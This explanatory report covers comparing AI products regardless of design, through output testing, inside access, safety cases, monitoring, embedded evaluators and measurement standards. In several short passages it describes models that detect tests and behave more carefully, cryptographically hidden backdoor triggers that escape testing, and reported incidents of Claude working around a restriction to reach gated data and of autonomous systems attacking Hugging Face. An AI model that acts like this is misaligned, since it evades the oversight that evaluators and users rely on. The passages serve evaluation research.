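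Inspection is more useful when behaviour depends on a feature missing from the tests. Suppose the pipeline reads two-digit years from 30 upwards as years in the 1900s, because most of them are customers' birth years. It reads this year's claim dates correctly, but in 2030 it will get every two-digit claim date wrong. Anyone who reads the date rule can see this. The single large model may make the same mistake, but it has no such rule to read. An evaluator who thinks of the problem can also find it without inspection, by filling in a form with a date in 2030.

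Good results on the qualities a test measures are weak evidence about the qualities it does not measure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a Stanford study of more than 500 image-recognition models. The study used five measures: accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different data, detection of unfamiliar data, calibration, and resistance to deliberately altered images. Almost every change to the training improved only one of them. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on broader data, which raised the combined score by more than 10%. Language models usually start that way, so they may do better than most of the models in the study, but the study did not test them.

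A model that detects a test might behave more carefully than it does in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's engines did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists test awareness among the reasons that testing only the finished model is not enough. Unlike the engines, a language model might do this without being programmed to, because details of a task can reveal that it is artificial. The insurer can largely avoid the problem by putting its test documents into the daily mail, where a letter looks the same whether or not a clerk will check the reading. Disguising a test is much harder for an agent that can move money or delete records, since a fully realistic test would have real consequences.

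### Srivastava's lower bounds

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts numbers on the problem of missing features. The analysis concerns systems that behave normally except on certain "trigger" inputs, which are rare in the test and common in use. Let ε be the share of triggers in the test, δ their share in use, L the difference in failure rate between triggers and other inputs, and m the number of test cases. The evaluator draws the cases at random and has to estimate the failure rate in use. For at least one of two systems, a safe one and one with the trigger, the evaluator's average error is then at least

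(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of this year's documents mentions a date in 2030, and 30% will do so in 2029. Two products read every document correctly, except that one of them misreads all the documents with such dates. A random test of 1,000 documents has a 90% chance of containing no such date, and the two products would then get identical results. Their error rates in 2029 will be 30% and 0%, so any single estimate for both will be wrong by at least 15 percentage points for one of them. Srivastava's formula gives a minimum average error of 6.8 points, which a tighter proof would double. The evaluator would need about 30,000 documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one such date.

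The bound assumes that the evaluator knows nothing about the inputs in real use. An evaluator who expected dates in 2030 would write a few test forms and find the fault at once. Srivastava therefore adds a bound for evaluators who choose each test in light of earlier results. Here the triggers follow a rule that looks random, so every input the evaluator might choose has the same chance ε of being one. The worst-case error is at least

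(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same ε and 1,000 tests, this limit is much lower, about 2 in 100,000, because triggers scattered at random are on average as rare in use as in the test. An evaluator who reported no failures would be wrong, but usually by too little to matter to the insurer.

Another result uses cryptography to hide a fault from testing. The system misbehaves only when two parts of an input match according to a secret function, and whoever supplies the inputs in real use has a key for making such pairs. Every real input can then be a trigger, but an evaluator without the key could test for centuries and never find one. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also describes sabotage, and someone would have to mark the insurer's letters before the system read them. Recording some of the marked letters and testing the system on them would expose the fault.

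Srivastava also shows that an evaluator can estimate the failure rate in use with a detector that recognises triggers from the system's internal state. If the detector is perfect, the formula guarantees an estimate within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, given about 990,000 inputs from real use and as many test inputs. But this evaluator has samples from real use, which the black-box evaluator lacks. Anyone with such samples and the correct answers could get the same guarantee without inside access by running the system on about 18,400 of them and counting the mistakes. The comparison between the two evaluators is therefore better evidence for testing on real inputs than for looking inside.

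These are worst-case results, and Srivastava acknowledges that they don't imply ordinary trained models have such triggers. They also don't affect the insurer's main claim. If the test documents are a random sample of the documents in use, triggers are equally common in both, and ε equals δ. With 2,995 documents, the first bound then never exceeds about 3 in 100,000, whatever the share of triggers. A test of that size with no failures still supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the current mix of documents, but not for next year's mix, for a region with few documents in the sample, or for a system that can distinguish a test from real work.

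### The case for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than outputs. It distinguishes white-box access to a model's learned numbers and internal calculations from "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. An evaluator can calculate a gradient, which shows how a slight change to any part of the input would change the output. Without this access, the evaluator would need about a million runs, changing one pixel each time, to learn the same about a million-pixel scan. With it, the evaluator can also study parts separately, such as a filter that blocks some of a model's answers, or train the model a little further to see whether it has abilities that ordinary prompts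 did not reveal.

Evaluators can often use outside-the-box information to learn which patients or documents were missing from the training data. They still judge the product by its results on those cases, so the manufacturer can use any design.

Internal evidence can also produce more useful confidence scores than the text of the answers alone, as it did in Alves and Vermeersch's experiment.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Auditors can easily repeat black-box tests and apply them to any kind of model. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the test resembles practice, and whether it does is in dispute.

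Comparing manufacturers' systems by their internals is difficult mainly because the methods for reading internals depend on the design. A detector trained on one model's internal state generally won't work on another's, and the pipeline's hand-written rules have no such state. An evaluator might find more faults in one product only because better tools exist for studying it. Internal signals also need confirmation, so if a detector suggests that a model is guessing at faded dates, the evaluator still has to check whether the model misreads them.

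### Controlling how software is made

Aviation relies heavily on rules about development, because testing can't show that aircraft are reliable enough. A failure that could destroy a large passenger aircraft should occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

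DO-178C, the industry standard that regulators accept for aircraft software, sets objectives for the development process. It has five levels, based on how much harm a failure could do. The most critical level has 71 objectives, and the lowest has none. Developers must write down requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and control every later change. For many objectives at the highest level, someone other than the developer must do the checking.

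The standard also requires evidence that the tests have exercised the code. Suppose the insurer's pipeline sends a form to a clerk if the date is missing or the sum is wrong. At the standard's highest level, tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Three forms are enough: one with no fault, one with only the date missing, and one with only the sum wrong.

DO-178C doesn't forbid neural networks, but its objectives suit software that people write line by line and work poorly for a large neural network. Processing a single document runs nearly all of the network's code, which mainly repeats the same kinds of multiplication. The network's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can trace a requirement such as "read a crossed seven as a seven" to particular ones. The pipeline's rules could meet the objectives, but the single model would have difficulty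 meeting them even if it made fewer mistakes.

Following a good development process also doesn't establish how well the software performs. No accepted formula converts 71 objectives into a failure rate, and two careful teams can produce software of different quality. An assessor can treat the process as a reason for prior confidence, as in conservative Bayesian inference, but must judge how much confidence it justifies. The insurer can still ask questions that apply to any design, such as how the manufacturer tests an update before release and what it does after a customer reports an error.

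### Safety cases

A safety case lets the manufacturer choose its evidence, as long as the evidence supports the required claims. The insurer could ask both manufacturers to justify the same three claims.

| Claim | Single model's evidence | Pipeline's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It misreads fewer than 1 in 1,000 of today's documents | A failure-free test on 2,995 of them | The same test |
| It will read dates from 2030 onwards correctly | A large test on forms with later dates | The corrected date rule and a smaller test |
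| It passes damaged pages to a clerk | A confidence threshold, tested on damaged pages | A rule about empty boxes, tested on the same pages |

Manufacturers can offer different evidence because the claims are about behaviour. But a manufacturer that chooses its own evidence can leave out anything unfavourable, so someone else has to look for ways each claim could be false.

For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR examined a private version of Anthropic's published assessment of the risks from AI that automates research, along with extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. However, it questioned one step of Anthropic's argument, because it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

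### Monitoring in use

Monitoring can detect changes that happen after the test, whatever the system's design. Suppose clerks reread a random 500 of the insurer's documents every month, and two or more misreadings trigger an investigation. If the system misreads 1 document in 2,000, the check will raise a false alarm about once every three years. If the error rate rises to 1 in 200, the check has a 71% chance of detecting it in the first month and a 92% chance within two months. By then the system may have misread about 100 documents, so monitoring is better suited to errors that people can correct than to fatal accidents.

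Incident reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody planned to measure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour by Claude, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have and working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal impact. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

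A buyer can't calculate a failure rate from a manufacturer's incident report without knowing how often people used the system and how many failures went unnoticed. A manufacturer that looks harder for failures will report more of them, so a raw count can make the more careful company look worse.

### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its promise after details emerged of an attack by its autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such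 as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive such access. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require some redactions.

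Redactions can remove much of what readers need to check an assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers advance faster. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and describe which important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust but can't check the reasoning themselves.

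OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors. Their tasks are narrower, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
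- **Goodfire** will study the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- **Transluce** will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff can examine selected models, including their unedited written reasoning, and many records from earlier training and tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

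OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only with OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence.

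Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. These restrictions matter because evaluators can't request records they don't know exist.

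### Why access is not yet evidence

The objection in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies to all these arrangements. To produce evidence about a product, an evaluator who has a desk and a company laptop still has to ask a specific question, decide what result would count against the manufacturer, and record enough for someone else to check the answer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, also says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. The insurer could not learn from any of the assessments announced so far how often a model misreads a form.

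Access can also make evaluators dependent on the company. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks companies to admit several evaluators and let them disclose how their conclusions differ.

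Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers, and the standard can't address an evaluator's fear of losing future access. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, but that there is not yet a settled system for paying independent evaluators.

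Unequal access also distorts comparisons between manufacturers. Suppose two products each have ten serious faults. An evaluator inside the first company finds eight, while one who can only send requests to the second product finds three. A buyer who compared these counts would choose the second product and penalise the first company for its openness. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors have to disclose their access and methods so that readers can interpret the results. The insurer should therefore rank the products on output tests that both have taken under the same conditions, and report inspection findings separately, stating the access behind each one.

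## The standards that comparison needs

Suppose two laboratories each test one of the insurer's products, and one reports an accuracy of 99.9% and the other 98%. The products could still be equally good if the first laboratory counted the boxes read correctly and the second counted the forms read without a mistake. If a form has 20 boxes and a product misreads each box with an independent chance of 1 in 1,000, it reads 99.9% of boxes correctly and 0.999^20, or 98%, of forms without a mistake.

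Two laboratories or two manufacturers have to agree on at least eight things before anyone can compare their results.

| To agree on | How two laboratories could differ |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | One counts misread boxes, the other misread forms |
| Domain description | "Low resolution" means below 200 dots per inch at one, below 150 at the other |
| Interface | One sends whole letters, the other sends single pages |
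| Trial procedure | One lets the product try again after a timeout |
| Metrics | One counts a refusal as a misreading |
| Uncertainty | One treats ten letters from the same customer as ten independent trials |
| Version identity | One tests the January release, the other the March release |
| Report format | One publishes results for each region, the other only a total |

No single standard covers all eight. Standards bodies and government institutes have written about most of them, but many of their documents are still drafts.

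### Vocabulary and domain

A 2026 NIST report lists terminology and test methods among the areas where AI most urgently needs standards. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 42106, *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*, has a term with several definitions in its own title. Its drafters searched three international terminology databases for "benchmarking" and got 76 results. Removing irrelevant entries and merging duplicates left 14 definitions, in which a benchmark could be a reference point, a method or a single value.

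Evaluators of language models also disagree about terms. *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance on automated tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks. It notes that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) organises existing terms rather than inventing new ones. This helps readers translate between reports, but it doesn't require laboratories to use the terms in the same way.

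Each kind of product still needs its own definition of failure. A general glossary can't determine whether a correct name with a missing accent counts as a misreading, so insurers would have to agree on that among themselves.

Automated driving has a standard way to write an operational design domain. The nearest equivalent for other AI systems is the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025). Under this draft, the developer describes the domain, lists the disturbances that can occur in it and sets thresholds. The test must then check every part of the domain against its own threshold, and try disturbances both separately and in meaningful combinations. Anyone who divides the domain into regions must justify the division, so that it doesn't skew the result.

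The draft also separates robustness inside the domain from robustness outside it. For software that transcribes the German spoken in Germany, background speech is a disturbance inside the domain, while Austrian German lies outside it. Testing the software on Austrian German lets users know how it would perform there, without implying that the manufacturer designed it for Austrian speakers.

This is close to a reliability profile with a pass mark for every region. But each developer chooses its own thresholds, so two products can both pass without being comparable. The draft also applies only to neural networks. It would cover the part of the insurer's pipeline that transcribes boxes but not the hand-written date rules, although a wrong date costs the insurer the same whichever part caused it. The December 2025 text is a draft international standard, the stage at which national bodies comment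 and vote.

### Interface, procedure and version

An interface standard specifies how a laboratory sends a task to a product and receives the answer. NIST publishes one for face recognition. For language models, evaluators can use software such as Inspect or Moonshot, which sends the same tasks to different models and logs the results in the same format. Complete products rarely have a common interface. If one of the insurer's products accepts whole letters and the other accepts single pages, the laboratory has to write separate code to connect to each, and a mistake in that code will look like a fault in the product.

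The most detailed guidance on trial procedure concerns language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. The draft covers tests in which software sets the tasks and scores the answers. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, and treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice.

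In Princeton University's comment on the draft, the research group behind the twelve reliability metrics argues that the draft focuses too much on capability. The draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also want evaluators to collect the system's stated confidence, which the draft leaves out. They suggest that every claim should specify whether a person will check the system's work, because 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for a system that acts alone.

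The points about confidence and checking apply directly to the insurer. A fixed number of repeated runs would suit it less well, because it usually learns more from testing new letters than from repeating old ones. A standard could instead require evaluators to report how many times they ran each task, and to repeat tasks whenever they make a claim about consistency.

AI 800-2 is probably still a draft. The comment period closed on March 31, 2026, but NIST's list of news up to December shows no final version, and the network's July guidance still links to the January text.

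The NIST centre that wrote it, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It now writes "SI" instead of "AI", which does not help establish a shared vocabulary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the centre's latest draft on November 24. The draft is about uplift, meaning how much a system improves what people can do, and is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

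The international network wrote its guidance to complement AI 800-2 and help independent evaluators. The guidance excludes agents, tests of safeguards, assessments that need specialist knowledge, studies of uplift, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret results. The insurer needs to do both, so it could use the guidance for only part of its evaluation.

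The network's advice on records is useful for almost any product, though. Evaluators should write down the plan and have it approved before testing, a practice known as preregistration. They should number each version of the test, so that readers can see whether its design has changed, and keep complete logs of the system's answers and the grader's decisions. Each log should show whether it came from a trial run or the final test.

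It is harder for laboratories to confirm that they are testing the same version of a product when it runs on its manufacturer's servers. A laboratory that has the model file can compute a hash, a short code that changes whenever the file changes, and another laboratory can use it to check that it has the same file. With a hosted product, both have to trust the version name the manufacturer gives. They can't confirm it by checking that the answers are identical because, as the network notes, answers can vary even with the randomness setting at zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests. Manufacturers could attach a version code to every answer and promise in the contract to change it with every update, but laboratories still couldn't verify the code directly.

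### Metrics and uncertainty

Metrics are the best-developed item on the list. ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 technical specification, covers the performance of systems that sort things into classes. Its measures include precision (the share of flagged items that belong to the class) and recall (the share of items in the class that the system flags). The F1 score combines the two.

A shared name is not enough, as the case of software that finds objects in pictures illustrates. Suppose the signature box on a form measures 100 by 50 pixels, and a product draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes overlap by 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000. Their intersection over union, the usual measure of a match, is

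4,000 / 6,000 = 0.67

A laboratory that requires 0.5 counts the signature as found, and one that requires 0.75 counts it as missed. Both would report an "F1 score".

*Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems*, a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), addresses this kind of difference. It defines about 40 measures and specifies which choices an evaluator must report for each, so that others can reproduce the result. It builds on TS 4213 for classification and adds the procedure for matching boxes.

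Measures of reliability are much less developed. The ISO/IEC drafters note that existing metrics mainly cover whether a system's answers are correct, and that reliability, maintainability, usability and security appear to have been left out. The twelve metrics from Princeton are one attempt to fill this gap, but the final paper corrected a formula in the preprint, which suggests that it's too early to write them into a standard.

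NIST's AI 800-3 offers a statistical method for estimating uncertainty, and the network tells evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, but neither ensures that laboratories report the same thing. One laboratory's interval may apply only to the questions in the test, while another's applies to all similar questions. A standard should require laboratories to state which population their interval refers to and how they treated related items.

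### A one-page report

The insurer could ask every manufacturer or laboratory for a page like the one below. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Misreads fewer than 1 in 1,000 accepted documents |
| Misreading | Any wrong name, date or amount; documents passed to a clerk count separately |
| Domain | English, Spanish and French; 100 dots per inch or more; up to 20 pages |
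| Sample | Random within each region, from October's mail; one document per customer |
| Answer key | Two clerks typed each document from the original; a third settled differences |
| System | Release 4.2, hosted by the manufacturer, confidence threshold 0.9 |
| Interface | One file per document, 30-second limit, no second attempt |
| Procedure | One run each, in a new session, November 2 to 6; plan fixed on October 12 |
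| Uncertainty | 95% lower and 95% upper bounds for October's mail, region by region |
| Interests | The insurer paid; the manufacturer did not see the documents beforehand |

The results follow underneath.

| Region | Share of mail | Accepted | Misread | Bounds per 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, clear | 70% | 3,800 of 4,000 | 0 | 0 to 0.8 | Within the limit |
| Printed, low resolution | 15% | 900 of 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 to 5.3 | Undecided |
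| Handwritten, clear | 10% | 450 of 500 | 9 | 10 to 35 | Over the limit |
| Handwritten, low resolution | 5% | 100 of 250 | 8 | 40 to 140 | Over the limit |

Nothing on the page depends on how the product works. Another insurer can replace the shares with its own, as long as its documents in each region are similar.

The page can't replace a paired comparison, so the laboratory also has to keep a file showing whether the product read each document correctly. The file lists each document under a code number that reveals nothing about the customer. If two products have read the same documents, anyone with both files can compare the products directly.

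### Europe's AI Act

A law can give manufacturers strong reasons to follow a measurement standard. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently over their lifetime. The instructions for use must include the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The insurer's form reader would probably not count as high-risk, but software that set people's premiums for life or health insurance would.

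The article regulates performance but not design. Its term "appropriate", however, is no easier to test than "sufficiently strong", the kind of phrase that ISO and IEC bar from their own standards. European standards are supposed to supply the detail. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

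The computer vision draft is one of several documents meant for this role. It refers readers to a companion draft, prEN 18229-2, for robustness, and to others for datasets and tasks. CEN cautions that the draft's metrics measure performance at one point in time, under defined test conditions, and don't by themselves guarantee stable performance in every setting. The draft also gives typical ranges of values to help people interpret a score, but a typical score may not be appropriate for a particular product, so someone still has to decide how accurate that product needs to be.

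These standards are late. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The computer vision draft went out for comment in March 2026, and its catalogue entry lists March 2027 as the forecast publication date. If it is published then, manufacturers will have about nine months with the final text before the December 2027 deadline.

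### The UN rules for automated vehicles

The global rules for automated driving are the most developed attempt to regulate AI products regardless of their design. The UN's vehicle forum adopted them in June 2026, with a version for each of two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, whose members include EU countries and Japan, a new regulation normally takes effect about six months after the UN notifies the members, unless more than a fifth of them object. This one should therefore take effect around the beginning of 2027. Members that apply the regulation then recognise each other's approvals. Under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, each country has to bring the rules into its own law.

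The regime combines several kinds of evidence because none of them is enough alone.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it is hard to compare between manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the company and its safety case | Whether the company looked for hazards and dealt with them | Each company chooses its own claims and evidence |
| Track tests | How the car reacts to a staged danger | There are too few trials to estimate a failure rate |
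| Road tests | How the car behaves in real traffic | No two drives meet the same traffic |
| Monitoring in use | Rare events and changes over time | Companies drive in different places and may detect incidents differently |

A track test might have a dummy pedestrian step out from behind a parked van. The same test can be applied to every car, whether it uses cameras or lasers, one network or many. But if a car passes all 20 trials of this kind, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is still 14%. The audit can cover many more situations, but the auditor mostly examines the manufacturer's evidence instead of measuring the car's behaviour. Monitoring provides the large samples that track tests lack, but only after the cars are on the road.

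These rules are designed to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough to approve, not which of two approved vehicles is safer. Sidley found no performance figures in the January draft, so two authorities could also disagree about what counts as safe enough. A city choosing between two robotaxi companies would also need a common description of its streets, a single definition of an incident, and incident rates per mile driven in similar conditions.

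Mutual recognition makes such differences matter more. If one country's authority is more lenient than the others, manufacturers have a reason to apply there, and the other countries then have to accept its approvals.

### What makes laboratories agree

Other industries use three tools to keep laboratories' results consistent: accreditation, comparisons between laboratories, and reference materials.

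ISO/IEC 17025 is the general standard for testing and calibration laboratories. It requires a laboratory to use suitable methods and trained staff, estimate the uncertainty of its measurements, keep records that allow someone to repeat the test, and check its results, for instance against those of other laboratories. An accreditation body sends assessors to confirm that the laboratory meets these requirements. Accreditation covers particular tests, not everything the laboratory does.

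Accreditation shows that a laboratory can carry out its method competently, but two accredited laboratories can still use different methods. One could count boxes while the other counts forms, so laboratories need to agree on a method before accreditation can help make their results comparable.

In a comparison between laboratories, each one measures the same thing without seeing the others' results. Suppose five laboratories receive the same release of a document reader and the same 10,000 documents. Four report accuracies close to 97.2%, and the fifth reports 95.0%. The organisers can check whether the stated uncertainties explain the gap by calculating

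E = |x − X| / √(U² + V²)

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value, and U and V are their 95% margins of error. If the margins are 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points, E is 2.2/0.36, or about 6. A value above 1 signals a disagreement that the margins don't account for. The fifth laboratory might then discover that its software shrinks every image before sending it.

The organisers can run another round in which each laboratory uses the same written description of the domain to collect its own documents. If the results were close in the earlier round but far apart in this one, the laboratories probably understand the description differently.

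A reference system is one whose behaviour is already known. The simplest is a program that looks up each of 1,000 documents in the answer key and returns the correct contents, except for 20 chosen documents that it gets wrong and ten others that it refuses. Any laboratory that doesn't report exactly 20 misreadings and ten refusals has a fault in its scoring. This check costs almost nothing and works for any task with an answer key, but it doesn't test how the laboratory chooses documents or handles a real product's settings.

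A model with downloadable weights can serve as a more realistic reference, since every laboratory can keep the same file. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation already publishes results for one such model, but NIST keeps the test data secret, so other laboratories can't try to reproduce the results.

In November 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led a joint pilot test of Llama 3.1 405B, and the international network later organised exercises on several languages and on agents. NIST also lists a joint US and UK exercise before the release of a model, and another in 2026. Such exercises help institutes share methods. But if the participants work out a common procedure as they go and publish one set of findings, readers can't tell how much their results would have differed if they had worked separately.

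Results are likely to differ widely between laboratories. Changing two settings almost tripled an OpenAI model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and two competent laboratories could easily have chosen those settings differently.

### One test for everyone or a test for each use

People who write standards disagree about how much of a test should be the same for everyone. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a method that favours tailoring (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). The draft, AI 200-2, describes four stages by which an organisation designs an assessment around its own objectives. The assessment uses "events" and "tools" to produce data on "blocks", which relate to the qualities the organisation wants to measure. For the insurer, an event might be a week of reading real mail, a tool might be the program that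 compares readings with the answer key, and a block might hold the data on misread dates. Comments on the draft closed on October 6, 2026.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. The argument is that a uniform metric can reward the wrong thing. For example, the ISO/IEC drafters note that it is much worse for a driverless car to fail to recognise a pedestrian than a street sign, but standard object-detection scores don't reflect this. They also point out that hospitals can act on only a limited number of a system's warnings, so a measure of how good the top few warnings are may be more useful than the overall scores developers usually report.

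The argument for uniform tests is that nobody can compare results from different tests. If ten insurers each design their own assessment, a manufacturer has to put its system through ten tests, and an eleventh insurer learns little from any of them. The repeated testing would burden small manufacturers most.

TR 42106 looks for a middle course in which the amount of testing depends on how much harm a system could do. It reviews schemes such as the five classes of Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which run from simple checks of correctness for harmless systems to a ban on the most dangerous. It criticizes such schemes because a single scale hides differences between kinds of risk, and because people who judge from experience tend to underestimate the chance of rare events. It proposes "levels of specification" instead, which would list the benchmarks that a system at each level of potential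 harm has to meet.

The proposal would base the level of testing on a system's complexity as well as its use, which fits badly with design-agnostic evaluation. It contrasts a simple statistical model that places advertisements with a large neural network that decides on home loans. Those uses deserve different tests, but if two products do the same job, giving the simpler one an easier test would favour a design. For the insurer's purposes, the level of testing should depend only on the use.

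A standard for the parts of a test, rather than the whole, would resolve much of the dispute. Insurers could agree on how to define a misreading, draw documents from a region and calculate the bounds. Each could then choose the regions that matter to it, set its own limits and apply its own shares. The results for clear printed letters would be comparable across insurers, even if only one in ten tested handwritten French. This works less well for agents, because a region such as "simple customer requests" can mean something different in every company's software.

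### Standards that become outdated

A standard can take years to write, and AI methods may change before it appears. For summaries of text, the table of metrics in TR 42106 lists only ROUGE, which counts the words or short phrases that a summary shares with a reference. Suppose the reference is "the claim was not approved" and a product writes "the claim was approved". All four of the product's words appear in the reference, so precision is 100%, and they cover four of its five words, so recall is 80%. The F1 score for single words is

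2 × 1 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.89

which looks good for a summary that tells the customer the opposite of the truth. A laboratory that followed the table and nothing else would miss the mistake.

Fixed test items become outdated even faster, because systems may soon solve nearly all of them, as they did with ARC-AGI-3. Publishing a standard set of items would also let manufacturers train on it. A standard should therefore specify how to collect and score new items, and leave the choice of items to each round of testing. For example, a standard can keep the same definition of a misread date for decades while testers use new letters every month.

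Voluntary guidance such as AI 800-2 is easier to revise than a standard that a law refers to, but nobody has to follow it, and a manufacturer can choose whichever version suits its product.

### Who writes the standards

The largest manufacturers have the most staff to send to standards committees and the most to gain from a favourable rule. NIST acknowledges that AI 800-2 reflects its centre's experience working with leading American AI organisations, and it invited industry representatives to the network's meeting on automated evaluation in December 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact with the US government for testing. The centre's duties include helping industry develop voluntary standards and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international ones.

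None of this proves that anyone has skewed a standard. Manufacturers know a lot about how their systems fail, and a committee without them would probably write worse tests. But a rule can favour a company without naming it. OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about whether a minimal interface was neutral, and both had reasonable technical grounds. If a committee had settled that question with only one manufacturer present, outsiders might never have noticed that there was a choice.

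Cost can also keep competitors out of a comparison. The ISO/IEC drafters note that comprehensive benchmarks for large AI systems require a lot of expertise and resources. A manufacturer with ten employees may have a better form reader but be unable to afford the test.

A committee can reduce these risks by trying a draft test on products with very different designs before adopting it, which should expose any hidden design rule. Buyers should also help write the test. NIST invited procurement specialists and business decision-makers to comment on AI 800-2, but a company that buys one AI product a year has little reason to read a long technical draft.

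Outsiders can't do this checking if the text is secret. In August 2026, the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced AI models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House disclosed neither the document nor the metrics. Results from such a framework might inform the government, but buyers couldn't use them to compare products.

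Large buyers can also create a common practice without waiting for a committee. NIST's centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, to help evaluate AI during procurement. If the GSA, or a group of insurers, considered only bids that included a one-page report in a fixed format, manufacturers would have a strong reason to produce one.
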